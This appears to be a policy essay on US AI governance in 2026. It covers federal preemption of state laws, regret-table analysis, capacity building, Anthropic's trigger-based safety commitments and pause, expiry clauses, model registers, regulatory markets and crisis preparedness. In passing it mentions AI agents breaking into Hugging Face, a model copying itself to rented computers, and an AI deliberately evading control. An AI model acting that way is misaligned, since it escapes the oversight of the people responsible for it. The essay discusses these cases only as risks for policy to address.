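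President Trump's executive order of December 2025 looks more like a backlash. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It set no safety rules in return. But the order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example, not SB 53, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that same month, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

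The White House later gave Congress a framework for national legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for children and consumers.

Since then, Congress has mostly argued about what states should get in exchange. The House draft of June 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combined a three-year preemption of state laws with federal safety rules. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups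 also objected. LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors changed the bill in that direction. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover. That won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The bill covers companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, instead of using a compute threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Department could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophe were imminent.

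Even this narrower preemption has a serious problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that it would take effect immediately, while the private organisations meant to assess developers would take years to set up. The preemption also has no expiry date. The Illinois audits concern the same catastrophic risks, so Congress could abolish them before the first one took place, with nothing equivalent to replace them for some time. That would make the bill worse for safety than its penalties suggest.

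Senate negotiators considered a similar exchange. A September draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

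This is mostly ordinary bargaining. Companies want one national rule, safety groups want stronger duties, and the state laws give each side something to trade. Without those laws, Congress would have much less to offer the industry in return for accepting federal penalties. The Hugging Face break-in also pushed some legislators towards tougher rules. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican proposed letting the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of dangerous models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

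The election strengthened the side that wants more regulation. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, asked the candidates for Senate Democratic leader to provide a "day-one plan" on AI. His letter called for outside evaluations and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senate Democrats were soon debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). If they do, they will write national rules before the Illinois audits begin and with at most a few weeks of public data on California's incident reports.

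## Which policies hold up when the future is uncertain?

If Congress writes national AI rules in 2027, informed people's estimates of the danger will probably still differ by a factor of 100 or more. Legislators who can't wait for agreement can look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures rather than best in one.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners usually start with a forecast and choose the plan that suits it best. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, starts with the plan instead. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

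1. Decision-makers set out their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They work out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Decision-makers compare the options, then either accept a plan or revise it and test it again.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 futures, and in about 120 of them the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the forecast. The expensive futures combined less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water.

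RAND then tested a version that began the same way but had the agency compare supply and demand every five years and invest more if the gap grew too large. That change accounted for most of the improvement, cutting the number of expensive futures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early spending on recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI. People who can't agree on how likely a disaster is can still tell one another what they would do if one began. But nobody has a model of how a licensing law changes the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas RAND could build its water model on existing planning software. So for AI, the method is more useful for finding a plan's weak points than for proving that the plan works.

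### A regret table

The invented losses below show how the comparison works. Each combines the harm from AI with the cost of the policy. "Building capacity" means the government hires experts, collects information and prepares to regulate, but restricts little for now. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the policy's loss minus the smallest loss any policy achieves in that future.

| Policy | Low risk | Serious and slow | Serious and fast | Largest regret |
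|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 (0) | 40 (30) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Licensing now | 30 (30) | 20 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Building capacity | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 60 (20) | 20 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should build capacity. Minimizing the largest regret doesn't require estimating probabilities, so people who disagree about the danger can all use this rule.

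The result depends on whether the government could use its new capacity in time. If it could not, and the loss in the fast future rose from 60 to 80, the regret would be 40 and licensing would be the better choice. The two policies tie at a loss of 70.

The answer also depends on the decision rule. If the government wanted never to lose more than 50, only licensing would qualify. Someone willing to use probabilities might also prefer licensing, because it has the lower average loss if the fast future is more than about 47% likely and the other two futures split the remaining probability equally.

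### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for building capacity. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly acquire the ability to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
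2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to handle its benefits and risks.
3. A technology with large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for this takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption matters most for the comparison with doing nothing, because a government that could build a competent regulator in a month could safely wait.

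Winter and Bullock would start by having companies publish what they safely can, send more sensitive details to a federal agency, and later submit to audits. Whistleblowers would be protected even if the danger they report breaks no law and even if they don't work on safety. The government would fund its testing centre properly, help companies protect their models from theft, and recruit a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies. Congress would leave state laws in place until it had a replacement.

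Most of this would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting taxpayers' money on a measure, because in the remaining 5% of cases it could affect the most important invention in history. That argument is sound for spending on staff and testing but would be dangerous for measures that could backfire, so they exclude anything that would seriously slow innovation.

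Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies and that powers to collect information are hard to abuse. They give much the same answer to the worry that flexible rules bypass the public, and add that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic action in a crisis.

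The third objection, that a government could use its new capacity to punish its enemies, worries them more. They deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. They also suggest officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They remind people who think private bodies could do the regulating that somebody still has to license and supervise those bodies.

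Requiring companies to report information is riskier than it looks. Reporting duties can grow without anyone voting to extend them. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. By 2023, inflation had cut that threshold to about a seventh of its original value, and banks filed more than 20 million reports that year. An AI regulator could also use a company's confidential test results against it in an unrelated dispute.

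In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise new powers won't be abused. One reader replied that the US Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence a week earlier, which makes it harder to build an expert regulator that outlasts an election.

A bigger weakness is that information changes little unless somebody can act on it. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a safety threshold by July, but METR could only publish its finding. A federal agency with the same information could at least have alerted officials with the power to act. In June those officials used export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes. Better information would have improved such a decision, but export controls would still not have been a good tool for it.

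Winter and Bullock have a good reason for leaving out emergency powers, but the omission makes their plan weakest if AI advances quickly. They accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but they don't describe how a government would recognise that point. Their plan is still clearly better than no action, and most supporters of stricter rules should want its measures too.

### Commitments with triggers

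One way to decide in advance when to act is to tie the action to an event. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help. A sceptic can accept such a commitment because it requires little if the danger never appears. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that nobody has to predict when the event will happen.

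The idea works only if someone notices the triggering event in time and then does what the commitment requires. Anthropic tested both conditions in November 2026, when it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

In its first safety framework, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in the February 2026 rewrite that Karnofsky led, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

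The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets two alternative conditions for the research threshold. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in a single year, plausibly because of automation. If more computing and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, the second condition would require them to make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

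Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plans differ considerably from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse by outsiders | Pursue ambitious security research and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards | Make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
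| Misuse by insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour | Make a strong case that no employee, including the chief executive, could do so either |
| Dangerous aims in the models | Assess the models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings | Make a strong case that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic could complete everything in the middle column and still be unable to make the case in the right-hand column. It had finished one of the planned measures before the announcement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

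Anthropic says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it means that reaching the trigger no longer guarantees Anthropic will take the precautions it considers necessary. The company has promised to go further in some cases if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

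The event was also hard to notice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. On 26 October the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared that the threshold had been met, based partly on expectations.

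Letting expectations count was sensible because a trigger that requires benchmark results will usually come too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and the filing described the company as still "evaluating the implications".

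Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The company's planned measures for the threshold did not include such a pause, so it used its discretion to respond more strongly than its written plan called for. This is evidence against the view that flexible commitments always end in inaction. However, the threshold concerns AI that speeds up research inside the company, and a pause in public releases does not by itself limit internal use.

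Anthropic can also change the thresholds that trigger a response under its policy. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. Some revision is healthy, because nobody knew in 2023 how to measure such capabilities. But if a company can change both the threshold and the response, its policy is more a plan than a commitment.

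Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because vague ones leave managers free to respond to competitors and give the company more room to bargain with regulators. False alarms could also discredit the whole system. In experiments on climate cooperation, people who did not know where a dangerous threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they wanted to succeed. AI developers know even less about where their thresholds should be.

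A law could fix some of this by letting an outside body decide whether a developer has reached the trigger. Without one, that decision depends on the developer, which has the most to lose if the trigger takes effect. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and the company's chief executive now wants legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles that include evaluators working inside the companies and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

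### Review dates and expiry dates

Legislators can also plan to reconsider a rule at a fixed time. A review clause requires someone to examine the rule but leaves it in force unless the legislature acts, while an expiry date ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. The difference matters in the United States because Congress passes few laws. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills it passed in 2023 became law.

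Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of still being useful after five years, and Congress has a 50% chance of acting in time, whether to repeal the rule or renew it. With a review clause, the chance of keeping a bad rule is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. With an expiry date, the chance of losing a good rule is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The expiry date is better only if keeping a bad rule does more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a good one.

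A review clause is usually enough for a reporting duty, which imposes little burden even when it has become useless. An expiry date makes much more sense for a licensing law. It also makes sense for federal preemption of state laws, because preemption prevents states from correcting a federal mistake.

An expiry date can also make legislators look at the evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a temporary programme to back private insurance against terrorism. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew it. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the programme to cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested thousands of combinations of assumptions and found that the programme would save money at almost any level of compensation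 above zero. Congress renewed the programme.

Expiry dates don't reliably remove powers that officials like. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Reviews have limits too. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's AI Act lets officials update many details but leaves its basic definitions fixed, including the choice to regulate models instead of companies. If regulating models was the mistake, reviewing the compute threshold every year won't correct it.

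### Registers and regulatory markets

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need better ways to make rules before they can settle what the rules should be. One proposal is a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose how they had trained and tested a model and what they knew about its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. Hadfield would require registration for models more advanced than those the government already understands, so nobody would first have to agree on how advanced a model must be to be dangerous.

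Registration would also let the government stop businesses from using a model. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work, and stop using it if the government suspended its registration. This partly answers the objection that information changes little without the authority to act on it, but it would also give officials a power similar to licensing, which they could abuse.

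The register would cover only models that developers want to deploy, so it would probably have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Suspending a model would also do little to stop criminals from running their own copies of open-weight models. Hadfield wrote that open-weight models were too small to count as frontier models, but the best ones have since nearly caught up.

Hadfield's most original proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a market for regulation. The government would set an outcome, for example that an AI model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the tests and requirements, and every AI developer would have to hire one. If a regulator failed to achieve the outcome, the government could revoke its licence without leaving the industry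 unsupervised, because the other regulators would remain.

A market of competing private regulators could attract money and technical staff that public agencies can't, and could quickly replace outdated tests. These advantages make it appealing when nobody knows how AI will develop. Hadfield admits that private regulators would want to please the developers who pay them, but thinks the threat of being shut down would keep the risk of capture no higher than at a public agency.

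That threat works only if the government can see whether a regulator is failing. It could count accidents involving driverless cars, but with AI catastrophes there may be nothing to count until it is too late. The government would then have to judge regulators by their tests, which requires the expertise it lacked in the first place. Regulators also face a conflict of interest if the companies they oversee choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the officially recognised agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Assigning regulators at random would reduce this conflict, as it did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it would also remove much of the competition Hadfield is counting on. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for catastrophes.

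### Preparing for failure

Rules on developers are meant to prevent a disaster, but a society can also prepare to withstand one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because a society that depends on a few protected systems is in serious trouble when one fails. Hadfield disagrees about how normal the technology is, but resilience would be useful whoever is right.

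Resilience is less useful against an AI system that deliberately evades control, since it could attack the defences as well. It is also hard to fund. Mengesha points out that everyone benefits from it while a few organisations pay, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

Governments often prepare for the wrong disaster. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's national risk assessment still leaves out new risks more than two years away and risks with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments start by working out what they would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises. For example, if a model copied itself to rented computers,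 a government would need a way to detect it and the legal authority to order the computers shut down.

They tried this on four kinds of crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and seizures of power. They compared several ways of setting priorities, such as choosing what helps in most scenarios or preparing only for the worst ones. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these methods. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated were indispensable, so lacking any one of the 12 could make the whole response fail. Far fewer were indispensable in the biological scenarios.

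These results are very tentative, because the researchers rated only 13 of 65 possible abilities, each at most twice, and did most of the rating themselves. Still, the contrast is plausible, because health agencies have dealt with epidemics before, while no agency has experience recovering control of an AI system.

Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file their crisis plans with a public authority in advance. Each plan would specify what would trigger a response and what resources were ready. The authority could then find gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act. It could also require a deposit that an organisation would lose if it failed to follow its plan. Publishing every detail would help attackers, so some plans would have to stay confidential. Such plans are inexpensive and would be useful even if every other rule failed.

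The choice of scenarios can distort any such exercise. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 scenarios for national planning. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which pushed the agency's priorities in that direction. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by covering every combination of a few chosen features, such as whether the harm was intended. Even so, most of their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

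### When the danger is fast and extreme

The regret table has the same weakness, because its result depends on which futures and policies are on the list. Suppose the government also considers an international halt to the development of more capable AI, with losses of 60, 30 and 10 in the three futures. The halt sets a new standard for the fast future, so every other policy's regret there rises by 30:

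| Policy | Regret if low risk | Regret if serious and slow | Regret if serious and fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Licensing now | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Building capacity | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Halt | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Licensing now beats building capacity, although the losses from both are the same as before.

If the fast future is also ten times as bad for every policy, the largest regret is 300 for licensing and 500 for building capacity, but still 60 for a halt, so the halt wins easily. But if cheating by rivals raised the halt's loss in that future from 100 to 500, licensing would win again. The method therefore can't settle the argument between people who fear a sudden, extreme danger and people who don't, because they start with different lists of possible futures and so get different answers.

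If AI risk is both fast and extreme, no cheap policy holds up in every future. Reporting duties, expert staff and crisis plans are worth having in nearly every future, and legislators should adopt them. But they would do little against a danger that went from first signs to catastrophe in a few months, unless someone already had the power to stop the AI work causing it and a way to check that it had stopped. Those powers are expensive, and a government could abuse them.

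Winter and Bullock reject a moratorium as bad policy and politically unrealistic. Preparing for one is easier to defend on their own reasoning, because it would keep the option open. Governments would have to track advanced chips, agree on inspections with their rivals and decide who could order a halt. This would cost much less than stopping AI development, but far more than an email every few months. The work would also have to begin years before anyone knew whether it was necessary.
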